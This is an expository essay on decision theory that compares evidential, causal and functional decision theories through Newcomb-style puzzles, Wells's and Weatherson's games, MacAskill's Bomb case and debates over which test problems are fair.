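Buyers can do better whether the light is on or off and still do worse overall, because the light is off for three-quarters of buyers and on for three-quarters of those who take the box for free. The result also holds with an imperfect predictor. Wells calculates that with one that is 99 percent reliable, buying is still better by about $200 in either case.

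Eva, an evidential theorist, can work out in advance that if she looks, she will buy and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the $2,000 fee, she will take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average, so she pays. Casey, a causal theorist, reasons that the light changes nothing in the box and that buying would cost her $3,000 whatever is there. She looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

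Over many rounds, Eva gets steadily poorer and Casey richer, though each finds the cheque half the time. Wells turns the old taunt around, asking "when it's fair, why ya poor?" In Newcomb's problem, Casey envies Eva's fuller boxes, but here Eva envies Casey's way of choosing.

The fee is essential to the argument, as an earlier case from Arntzenius shows. There, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games. A bettor must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox, and a perfect predictor tells her beforehand whether she will win. According to EDT, she should back the Red Sox whatever she hears, since a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. Yet people who always back the Red Sox lose 70 cents a game on average, while those who always back the Yankees gain 70 cents.

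Ahmed and Price objected that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong population of acts, and Wells agrees that Arntzenius's case fails. Among bettors who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among bettors who hear that they will lose. The first two columns of the table above show the same pattern, with buyers ahead under either light. If Wells compared only people who had seen the light, his case would fail for the same reason. The fee moves the comparison back to a time when Eva and Casey both know only that the coin is fair.

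Adding a fee doesn't fix the baseball case, because a causal theorist's best bet still depends on which bet she expects to make. She can't count on always backing the Yankees, so she too pays to silence the predictor. This problem doesn't arise in Wells's game, where taking the box for free is $3,000 better whatever she believes.

One objection is that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself. If she could bind herself at the start to look at no charge and then take the box for free, she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why one ends up richer than the other.

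### Ahmed's reply

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has presented any decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with equal opportunities. He argues that Wells's example could describe four different decision problems, and that in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though the EDT followers typically have better opportunities. He also gives a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up poorer.

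The central objection, as Weatherson describes it, is that Eva and Casey have different evidence when they decide whether to pay the fee. Eva knows that she will follow EDT after seeing the light, and Casey knows that she will follow CDT. They therefore face different choices, so comparing their winnings is unfair. Weatherson thinks this objection defeats the riches argument itself, because the players in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations. The two-boxer thinks the closed box is empty, and the one-boxer thinks it is full.

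However, the cases differ in a way that matters for EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the two players agree on how likely the million is if they take one box and if they take both. They differ only in which they will do. In Wells's game, they expect different results from the same act, since looking at the light leads Eva to an average loss of $2,000 and Casey to an average gain of $1,000. EDT evaluates acts by these conditional expectations, so an evidential theorist can consistently say that Newcomb's players face the same choice and that Eva and Casey face different ones.

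Casey has a good answer. Looking is bad for Eva only because of what EDT will recommend next. If she may treat her later choice as part of her circumstances, like the weather, then the choices EDT recommends never count against it. A person who knows she will be tempted later does have to plan around it, and paying to avoid the temptation can be sensible. But Eva's case is odd because she expects to forget nothing and to reason correctly by her own standards, and she still pays to prevent that reasoning.

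Unlike the transparent boxes, the game favours one theory. It also comes close to a test that an evidential theorist could accept beforehand, because until she sees the light, the contents of the box are independent of her choice in both her sense and the causal theorist's. But the result still depends on how one groups the players. Casey wins if everyone who declines to pay counts as making the same choice, while Eva's payment is reasonable if people count as making the same choice only when they expect the same things to follow from it. Causal and evidential theorists have their own reasons for preferring different groupings, so the verdict depends on their dispute.

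### Counting the wealth a choice creates

Gallow explores the other repair, which keeps Newcomb's problem and changes what is counted. Chloe, his two-boxer, first tries, as Wells does, to find a single set of circumstances in which to compare herself with Erica. Her attempt fails in a game with two doors. The predictor leaves $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to choose, and it is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who always takes the black door averages $20, but in the same circumstances the white door would have averaged $80. The same is true with the colours reversed, so if each choice has to be the best one in its own circumstances, choosing either door is irrational.

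Chloe then imagines circumstances midway between the two, where the money is behind each door half the time and either door averages $50. But a player who always takes the black door can find money there half the time only if the predictor is no longer reliable. Erica objects that Chloe is now pretending to be unpredictable when she knows she isn't. Chloe concedes and gives up the search for equal circumstances.

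Her new proposal leaves each player in the circumstances she would expect to meet. The wealth that a choice creates is the player's average winnings minus the average she would have got in those same circumstances by choosing the other option. When there are two options, the rational one is the one that creates more wealth or, if both destroy wealth, destroys less. With a 90 percent predictor, Newcomb's problem comes out like this:

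| | Average winnings | Average from the other choice in the same circumstances | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

Erica gets rich even though she wastes $1,000 a round, like an heir who invests badly. In the door game, each choice wastes $60 on average, so Chloe may take either one.

Erica asks why they shouldn't count how much each player's fortune rises. Chloe answers with a version in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before she chooses. Erica's fortune then doesn't rise when she declines the thousand, and Chloe's rises by $1,000. The two versions differ only in where the money is, so the right measure must rank the players the same way in both. This is a good argument against comparing fortunes before and after, but an evidential theorist can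 accept it without agreeing that the comparison should be with what the other choice would have brought.

The measure also gives advice that isn't obviously right even from a causal point of view. In another game, envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected her to take X. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Players who take X average $10 and would have got $20 from Y, so they waste $10. Players who take Y get $20 and would have averaged $90 from X, so they waste $70. By Chloe's measure one should take X, even though players who take X average half as much money as those who take Y. The usual argument for two-boxing, that it is better whatever the predictor did, doesn't support taking X, because X is better only if the predictor expected Y.

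Erica may have no reason to care about creation in this sense. She agrees that leaving the thousand didn't cause the million to be there, but she thinks the choice earns credit for the million simply by being good evidence of it. Chloe's measure rules out that credit from the start, because it is based on what the other choice would have brought with the contents of the box held fixed.

The result depends heavily on which facts we hold fixed. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, and we hold fixed whether it was right. A one-boxer averages $900,000 and would have averaged $101,000 by taking both boxes. By this measure, one-boxing creates $799,000 and two-boxing destroys the same amount. Gallow rules out this calculation by requiring the fixed facts to be ones the player has no control over, but a one-boxer disputes whether control is what matters.

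The wealth-creation test picks a winner in Newcomb's problem, but only a causal theorist has grounds to accept it in advance, and its verdict reverses when we describe the possibilities the way the evidential theorist prefers. Gallow doesn't claim otherwise. Chloe gets the connection between riches and rationality that she wanted, one she could believe in herself, but Erica ends the conversation "perfectly happy" with her original view.

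### A game where the riches change sides

If causal theorists could point to a game in which they got richer by ordinary counting, they might not need a new measure. Weatherson has such a game, and it sets EDT against Gallow's theory. A fair coin lands and the player sees the result. She then announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has not seen the coin guesses how it landed. The demon has already forecast her whole strategy, meaning what she would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. Her payoffs, in units of value, are:

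| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she announces Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she announces Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she announces Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she announces Down | 0 | 44 |

On all the theories, she should announce Up after heads, but they differ on what she should do after tails. If she announces Up after tails too, and the demon expected this, her announcement doesn't reveal how the coin landed. The demon then guesses at random, and she averages 34. If she announces Down after tails, and the demon expected this, the demon knows the coin landed tails, and she gets 44. So on EDT she should announce Down after tails.

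By Chloe's measure, she should announce Up. When the demon expects Up, announcing Down would surprise it into guessing at random, for an average payoff of 22, so Up creates 12. When the demon expects Down, announcing Up would fool it into guessing heads, for a payoff of 40, so Down creates only 4.

A follower of EDT therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up, so the demon always guesses at random, and she averages 127. If the person who ends up richer on average is the one who chooses well, then EDT is refuted.

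Weatherson points out that Ahmed's complaint about Eva and Casey doesn't apply here. When the coin lands tails, both players believe the same things about the coin, about the demon, and about what they would have announced after heads. An evidential theorist can still reply by comparing people who saw the same side of the coin. Among those who saw tails, the ones who announce Down do better, averaging 44 against 34. The others are richer overall because of what they win after heads. They then make the same announcement as a follower of EDT but average 220 against her 40, because the demon can't tell from their announcement how the coin landed.

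The game doesn't vindicate causal decision theory either. Weatherson distinguishes four families of causal theory that all recommend two-boxing but give different advice in this game. Some recommend announcing Down, as EDT does, and others permit either announcement. He also shows that changing one payoff can change which follower ends up richer. If the payoff of 400 were 50, a follower of Gallow's theory would average 39.5, and the follower of EDT would be richer. The break-even point is 60. Yet that payoff can arise only after heads, when the theories give the same advice, and neither theory uses it to decide what to do after tails.

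Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently appeal to riches. The comparison ranks theories by how well off a person would have been if she had adopted them before the coin landed, and neither EDT nor Gallow's theory recommends choosing on that basis. So neither side's own theory gives it a reason to treat the totals as a sign of who is right. His objection doesn't apply to philosophers such as Greene, who think that a decision theory should be judged by how well the people who use it do.

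## Should we score acts, decision theories or policies?

Greene thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree mostly because they are running different experiments. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who varies one thing, the independent variable, keeps everything else the same, and records what happens to the patients. A decision theorist can do this in thought, because the description of a problem fixes the results. Like the pharmacist, anyone who claims that one way of choosing "does better" in Newcomb's problem must first decide what to vary.

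Philosophers often defend a decision theory by deriving it from axioms about rational preference. Greene would rather start with the results and infer the principles from them. He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer matching on heads to matching on tails, so players who rely on it pick at random and match half the time. Most people say heads and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

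### Three experiments on the same boxes

An experimenter could vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the contents of the closed box. Taking both boxes wins this comparison, which is the one Chloe asked for in Gallow's dialogue.

She could instead vary the act and hold fixed only what it gives no evidence about. This is Erica's comparison, and taking one box wins. Greene calls this a nonstandard experiment, since it tests for a correlation rather than an effect, but he doubts this will trouble evidential theorists.

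She could also vary the decision theory that people use. Some of her imagined subjects use a theory that recommends taking one box, and others use a theory that recommends taking both. The predictor studies each of them before filling the closed box. Those with the one-box theory nearly always get the million, and their theory helped cause this by leading the predictor to expect one-boxing.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Winner in Newcomb's problem | Winner if both boxes are transparent |
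|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box |

The last row relies only on cause and effect, so someone could agree with causal theorists that only effects matter and still recommend taking one box. For this reason Greene calls it "a needless distraction" to treat Newcomb's problem as a dispute about how to define expected utility.

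The table shows how "one-boxers do better" and "two-boxers do better" can both be true, since they describe the results of different experiments. It doesn't settle which experiment to run. Greene's reason for testing theories is that rationality shouldn't hold people back. People fail to get what they want because they lack ability, have false beliefs or run into bad luck. If two groups don't differ in any of these ways and one still does worse, it seems odd to say that its members do worse because they are more rational.

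A causal theorist can repeat Chloe's complaint that the predictor didn't leave everyone the same amount of money. Greene would say that people's theories cause this difference, which makes it part of what the experiment measures. The two have different experiments in mind, and each is right about their own.

### Removing the effect of false beliefs

Experiments measure what happens, but most decision theorists judge a choice by what the chooser believed. In Nozick's original description of the problem, the chooser has enormous confidence in the predictor, but the predictor may not be accurate. If it filled the closed box at random, one-boxers would end up with $1,000 less than two-boxers on average. So people who say that one-boxers end up richer are assuming more than the description states.

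Greene makes the assumption explicit with what he calls an idealized experimental resolution. The experimenter describes the chooser's relevant beliefs, including her views about what depends on what, and imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that the chances match the chooser's degrees of belief. The experimenter then works out how different acts or theories do on average in that situation. If the chooser is 99 percent confident in the predictor, the imagined predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the familiar averages follow.

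All sides have reason to welcome this step, because it doesn't count followers' mistakes against their theory or require anyone to say in advance whether acts or theories matter.

Decision theories can be easier to score than acts. In Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, a man must choose whether to be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in the city where it expects him to be. The more the man leans towards Damascus, the more likely he thinks it is that going there would kill him. His estimates of what each act would cause keep shifting, so there is no fixed situation in which to score the acts. Scoring the theories is easy, because nearly everybody dies whichever theory they use. If one city is pleasanter, the better theory is the one that sends people there.

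In a variation by Ahmed, the man can pay $1 to let a coin that Death cannot foresee choose his city. Half of those who pay survive, and nearly all who don't pay die, so a test of theories favours paying. A test of acts seems not to, because a trip to Damascus chosen by the coin has the same effects as any other, apart from the lost dollar. Greene suggests that a causal theorist might still have a reason to use the coin. If the man has no reason to prefer either city, he must break the tie somehow, and a coin is less likely than his own habits to lead him to Death.

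### The smoking lesion

Testing theories can give different verdicts from EDT, as the smoking lesion problem shows. In this problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99 percent of the time and people without it 1 percent of the time, whether or not they smoke.

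On the usual reading of EDT, the agent considers the difference, *d*, between her probability of having the lesion if she smokes and her probability of having it if she refrains. Her probability of cancer is 0.98 × *d* higher if she smokes, because the lesion raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The expected cost is $980,000 × *d*, which outweighs the pleasure of smoking if *d* exceeds about 0.001. On this reading, she should therefore give up smoking even if smoking is only slight evidence of the lesion.

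In Greene's resolution, some independent process gives the lesion to a certain share of the population, and neither the choice to smoke nor the theory behind it affects who gets it. Smokers and abstainers therefore die at the same rate, but smokers also get the pleasure of smoking. Smoking does better whether the experiment varies acts or theories. If people's theories influenced who got the lesion, the case would become an ordinary Newcomb problem.

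Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same contrast by offering a causal theorist two binding commitments. She would accept a commitment to take one box if it took effect before the predictor made its forecast, because it would make the million more likely. She would refuse a commitment not to smoke, even one that took effect before the cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health. So it is consistent to take one box and also smoke, and even a causal theorist has reason to distinguish the two cases.

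An evidential theorist needn't accept that this counts against her theory. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. If she notices the craving before she decides, she already has the evidence about the lesion, so smoking gives her no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Greene leaves open whether a sound version of it exists.

### Dispositions, resolutions and whole strategies

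Philosophers tried scoring dispositions rather than individual acts long before Greene proposed his experiments. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. He also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later.

Greene restates this as the view that one should perform an act if, at some earlier time, it was best to follow a plan that includes it. He objects that Gauthier doesn't specify the earlier time. Before the forecast, the best plan for Newcomb's problem is to take one box, but an hour after it, the best plan is to take both.

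In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen makes the score depend on when a person actually makes a resolution. A woman who hears about the predictor in advance can see that a plan to take one box is best, resolve to follow it and then keep to it. But in the usual story, she learns about the forecast only when she sees the boxes. She has made no resolution, so on McClennen's view, as Greene reads it, she takes both and gets the thousand.

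Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, removes the need for an actual resolution. He starts from a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that all the offers fit into two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units.

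No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many, so each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others. She can foresee that if she takes them all, she will gain 1 unit of apple and lose 10, leaving her 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne replied that the lesson is about Eve's powers. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces, standard decision theory would recommend doing so, and she would be well fed and still in Eden. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has more options and therefore faces a different problem. Omniscience would help her too, but a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient is still flawed.

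His alternative is to score a comprehensive strategy, which specifies an act for every decision problem one might face. Its value is

*V*(*S*) = Σ *c*(*w* : *S*) × *u*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all the ways *w* the world might be, *u* is how much the agent values each of them, and *c* gives her initial degrees of belief, from before she had learned anything about the case. The colon is a placeholder. It can mean "given that she follows *S*", as an evidential theorist would have it, or "if she were to follow *S*", as a causal theorist would. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does whatever it prescribes for someone in her present position, with her present evidence.

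People have asked Meacham why it is reasonable for an agent to follow her initial beliefs when she now knows more. He answers that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the question assumes that his theory is false. This is fair, but he can't use it as an argument for his own theory, and he doesn't try. He rests his case on the theory's verdicts about examples, and admits that some of these are strange. If a woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes, on his theory she should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

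Greene objects that the theory can't deliver both of the verdicts he wants. It says to smoke in the lesion case only if one reads the colon causally. On that reading, planning to take one box pays only if the forecast is still to come, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know the date. Suppose she gives probability *p* to being earlier than the forecast, and the predictor is nearly perfect. The one-box strategy then gains her about *p* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so it is better only if *p* is above about 0.001. Whether she should take one box would then depend on how much of history had passed when the predictor made its forecast, which seems irrelevant.

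Greene's own proposal also depends on a starting point, which he sets at the time when a person could first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it, and he says the experiment would then test whatever produced her rather than her rationality. On FDT she should still take one box, since a good enough model of her reasoning depends on the same decision procedure whenever the predictor built it. So two philosophers can agree to score something larger than acts and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because they start the test at different times.

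### What "gets the most utility" means

Yudkowsky and Soares first define "utility achieved" as the amount we would expect an agent to get on average if she faced a dilemma repeatedly. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) agrees with the spirit of judging theories by utility but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't keep to one definition. He says they sometimes compare people who follow the different theories. Elsewhere they compare average results in a single dilemma, expected utility without saying from what time it is calculated, or how well an agent would do in situations other than the one she is in.

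MacAskill separates two distinctions that these passages mix together. The first is about what a theory evaluates, which might be acts, characters, motives or sets of rules. A theory can evaluate one of these by its results and another only indirectly. For example, some moral philosophers judge sets of rules by their consequences, but judge acts by whether they conform to the best set.

He also distinguishes a standard of rightness from a procedure for deciding. In chess the standard is checkmate, but nobody plays well by thinking only about checkmate, so players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, someone can meet the utilitarian standard in every act without having heard of utilitarianism, and learning about it might make her behave worse by that standard.

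MacAskill thinks the claims for FDT mostly concern the lifetime utility of an agent who uses it, so they are claims about decision procedures. If so, he argues, FDT would not be competing with CDT and EDT, which are standards for judging acts. The best procedure would also vary with the world an agent lives in. It wouldn't look like any of the three theories, because considering every possible act and every state of the world would take years, and people get by on rough rules instead.

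Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would think it great news to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that if she might carry a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. One commenter on his post objected that she either has the gene or doesn't, so her decision theory can't affect it. The commenter is right if the question is which theory would do her the most good. MacAskill's answer makes sense if the question is which theory we should most hope to hear she follows, because a daughter who follows EDT would refrain from smoking, and those who refrain are less likely to have the gene. The phrase "great news" suggests the second question, but that is the evidential theorist's way of scoring.

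MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can be right to betray the other player and also right to be someone who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person one is. These verdicts don't conflict, because one is about an act and the other is about what sort of person to be. On this view, a causal theorist can accept every result of the experiments on theories and still think she should take both boxes.

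### The Bomb

In MacAskill's main example, a woman's life depends on whether we score acts, decision theories or policies. She faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs her $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the woman to forecast her choice, and put the bomb in Left only if the forecast was Right. The predictor's forecasts are wrong once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases. She left the woman a note explaining that she forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. Nobody else is alive, and nobody will ever predict the woman's behaviour again.

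On CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. MacAskill says that on FDT she should take Left and burn. If her decision procedure returned "Left" in this situation, the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, so there would be no bomb.

To score this as a policy, we must consider what she would do if she found the bomb in Left. If there is no bomb, she takes Left for free under either policy.

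| Policy | Predictor forecast Left, so no bomb | Predictor forecast Right, so bomb in Left |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left even if it contains the bomb | Costs nothing | She dies |
| Take Right if Left contains the bomb | Costs nothing | Costs $100 |

Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death. A woman with the first policy finds the bomb once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases, so her expected loss is *D* ÷ 10<sup>24</sup>. A woman with the second policy nearly always finds the bomb and pays $100 to avoid it, so her expected loss is almost exactly $100. The first policy is therefore better if *D* is less than $10<sup>26</sup>, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. If 10<sup>24</sup> women followed each policy, we would expect one woman in the first group to burn to death and the second group to pay a total of about $10<sup>26</sup>.

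To score it as an act, we look only at what she can still do. She can see the bomb, so the middle column of the table no longer applies. Taking Left would save her $100 but would certainly kill her. MacAskill generalises this into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the most utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect it.

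### How defenders of FDT reply

Abram Demski, who researches theories of this kind, answered in the comments that the woman is like a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. A bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in its favor doesn't become foolish because it loses. Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the objection to calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

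The comparison supports the policy, but it leaves out a difference that matters to a causal theorist. The woman hasn't lost anything yet and can still pay $100 and live, while the passengers can't get off a falling plane and the gambler can't withdraw a stake she has already lost.

A better reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out conduct that many people admire. Suppose that a good predictor offers a woman a bet on a fair coin, in which she receives $2 if she wins and is asked for $1 if she loses. The predictor pays out only if it forecasts that she would pay after losing. Once she has lost, refusing to pay is certain to leave her $1 better off, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse. The predictor foresees this and never pays her, so she gains nothing, whereas someone who would pay after losing gains 50 cents a round on average.

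Commenters made the same point with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that she will pay $1,000 once they reach town. By then she is already safe, so she is certain to be better off keeping the money.

The principle looks less obvious in these cases than in the bomb case. But they don't refute it, because a causal theorist can treat paying as she treats one-boxing. She can say that, before meeting the predictor, it is better to become someone who pays, but that paying is not the better act afterwards. Most people admire those who keep their word, but this doesn't show whether they approve of the person or of the act.

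Demski also defended a precise version of the policy standard, on which a theory does well if its policies have the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill thinks this can't be right. If someone used to prefer avocado sandwiches and has since discovered that she prefers hummus, ordering avocado has the higher expected utility on her earlier beliefs, but she should obviously order hummus. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what she learns. On her earlier beliefs, "order whichever I turn out to prefer" had higher expected utility than "order avocado whatever happens". This fully answers the sandwich example. The policy standard differs from ordinary advice only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens to her in cases where she observes something else, as in the Bomb case.

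Another reply is that she may not be able to know that she is the person in danger, because the predictor used a simulation of her. If the simulated woman saw an empty Left box, the simulation shows only that she takes a free box when it is safe. If the real woman then sees a bomb, the predictor has made one of its rare errors, and she should take Right even by the policy standard. If the simulated woman saw the bomb and the note, the real one can't tell which of the two she is, and taking Left might keep the bomb out of the box. The commenter who raised this point conceded that a woman who cares only about herself, and not about copies of her, should still take Right. Her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and taking Right saves her life if she is real.

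One could also doubt that she should trust the figure of one error in 10<sup>24</sup>, although MacAskill is entitled to stipulate it and Greene's resolution would treat it as accurate. If she is firmly disposed to take Left, finding the bomb there should make her suspect that someone has misinformed her about the predictor. Such doubt may explain part of the horror at taking Left, since nobody has ever had grounds for so much confidence in a forecaster.

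Greene doesn't discuss the case, but his way of dating the experiment seems to count against taking Left. If the predictor died before the woman could adopt any decision theory, her theory had no effect on where the bomb went. An experiment on theories would then compare people who find a bomb in Left equally often, and those who pay $100 would do better.

### Doing well and choosing rationally

Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal and later published his reasons for finding it unpersuasive, accepts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that people are sometimes better off being irrational. He calls this standard lore among decision theorists. For example, someone who would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer may never receive a demand, while someone who gives in whenever that is the sensible choice will receive many.

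Schwarz imagines a person who is already being blackmailed. Paying $1 once will save her from ruin, and she will never be in such a position again. On FDT she should refuse if the blackmailer is a reliable enough judge of who pays. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. But he adds that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

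A commenter pointed out that FDT doesn't always forbid paying a blackmailer. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and threatens damage worth $100,000. He always approaches people who would pay, and approaches others by mistake with probability *e*. A policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs *e* × $100,000 on average, so refusing is better only if *e* is below one in 100,000. Schwarz answered that his objection only needs such a reliable blackmailer to be possible, and that the case then has the same structure as Bomb.

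He also denies that followers of FDT simply do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Refusers gain because they face blackmailers less often. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this advantage, as an engineer would if she wanted to build an agent that got the most utility over its lifetime. But the best design depends on the agent's surroundings, and the engineer could also build an agent that follows CDT but is vengeful enough to prefer ruin to paying. Blackmailers would avoid this agent too. So refusers' success doesn't show that they reason well, because ordinary reasoning combined with unusual desires can produce the same behaviour.

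FDT's defenders can fairly answer that they are asking what an agent should do given her desires, and that giving her new desires doesn't tell her how to satisfy the ones she already has.

Schwarz describes a case in which he thinks FDT does badly even by the engineer's measure. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that it would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have the child, while a follower of CDT would stay childless and be content.

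Commenters objected that the story is unstable, because the father would have had the same reason only if his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that he had required only that the son have reason to believe this. That is enough to describe the son's choice but makes the case a weaker test. If FDT's followers are poor here only because the son has a false belief about his father, Greene's resolution would remove the difference.

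In January 2019, replying to another commenter, Schwarz proposed judging theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. This measure counts the person who pays the blackmailer as successful and ignores how she came to meet him. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by it, but admits that "I can't prove to you that my test is more adequate". He also doesn't think FDT's supporters have an independent measure on which FDT always wins, even across the problems they count as fair.

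Years later, a commenter suggested treating thought experiments like automated software tests. Each problem would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory would pass if its strategy scored highest. Schwarz answered that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. A program that scores strategies from before the forecast and one that scores them from after it would both run without errors, but they would give the highest score to different strategies in the Bomb problem.

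### What else could choose the unit?

We can choose what to score according to a person's purpose, without relying on a decision theory. An engineer needs a procedure to build into an agent, a parent wants to know what habits to teach, and someone standing in front of two boxes needs to know which to take. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can largely agree on the engineer's question once they have settled what kind of world her agent will live in. If each question had its own answer, little disagreement would remain.

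Defenders of FDT don't accept that the questions are separate. In his comments, Demski argued that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. MacAskill and Schwarz see no reason to accept the second claim, which needs something like Gauthier's premise that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational.

That premise isn't true of causes in general. It can be wise to take a sedative before an operation, but that doesn't make the patient's drowsy remarks wise. The sedative may be a poor comparison, since a drugged patient has lost the use of her reason and the woman at the boxes is thinking as clearly as ever, but that doesn't give a causal theorist a reason to accept the premise.

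Both sides might agree to score whatever the chooser controls, but they would disagree about what counts as control, just as they disagreed about what counts as "making a difference" in the argument from riches. A functional decision theorist will say that the woman controls what her decision procedure returns, and that the forecast depended on it.

Satan's apple comes closest to giving causal theorists a reason of their own to look beyond single acts. It has no predictor, and Eve's own choices cause her entire loss, which is a loss by her own standards. If she evaluated her choices together, she would stop in time. A causal theorist might therefore conclude that we should score plans rather than separate acts.

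But this gives the woman in front of Newcomb's boxes no reason to take only one. Eve's plan covers choices still ahead of Eve, and if the woman evaluates all her own remaining choices together, taking both boxes still gets her $1,000 more. To favor taking one box, she would have to evaluate a plan from before the forecast, and Eve's case doesn't support starting that early.

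## Can a fair set of test problems be defined?

Schwarz would judge decision theories by their results across a wide range of problems, and FDT's supporters by their results across the fair ones. Either way, the ranking depends on which problems are included, because anyone can write a problem that makes a given theory lose.

The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* gives a crude recipe for a problem that puts followers of any given theory, A, at a disadvantage. An all-knowing being offers two envelopes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds a billion dollars, but only if the person choosing doesn't follow A. Followers of A can't get the billion whichever envelope they choose.

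The post also gives a subtler recipe that doesn't mention any theory. If A and B are different theories, they must recommend different choices in some problem. The being works out what the player would do in that problem and puts $1,000,000 in an envelope only if she would choose as B recommends. Followers of A lose again, however sensible their choice in that problem would be. Lewis's predictor couldn't reward whatever EDT condemned, because promising the reward changed EDT's verdict. This being avoids the contradiction by rewarding the choice the player would make in a different problem.

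Repeated prisoner's dilemmas work the same way. A player who ever cooperates does worse than she could have against an opponent who always betrays, and a player who opens with betrayal does worse than she could have against an opponent who cooperates until betrayed and then never cooperates again. No strategy is best against every opponent, and according to the post, probably no decision theory is best in every problem.

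Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a mind reader could give a million dollars only to followers of EDT, and that a problem could put any theory's followers at a similar disadvantage. So comparing theories by how well their followers do requires a rule about which problems count, and that rule needs a justification other than which theory it favors.

### Three rules

Yudkowsky had already proposed his own rule, which admits only "decision-determined" problems. In these problems, the procedure that determines what each player receives may depend on coin tosses and the state of the world. The only facts about the player it may use are what she chooses, or what sort of choice she would make, in a decision she actually faces at some point in the problem. It may not depend on her genes, her name or her way of reasoning.

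The rule concerns the procedure because a record of past results can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The length of the illness would seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine, even if only people with a certain gene had ever tried B and everyone else would have been ill for just a day after taking it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They describe this as an informal notion.

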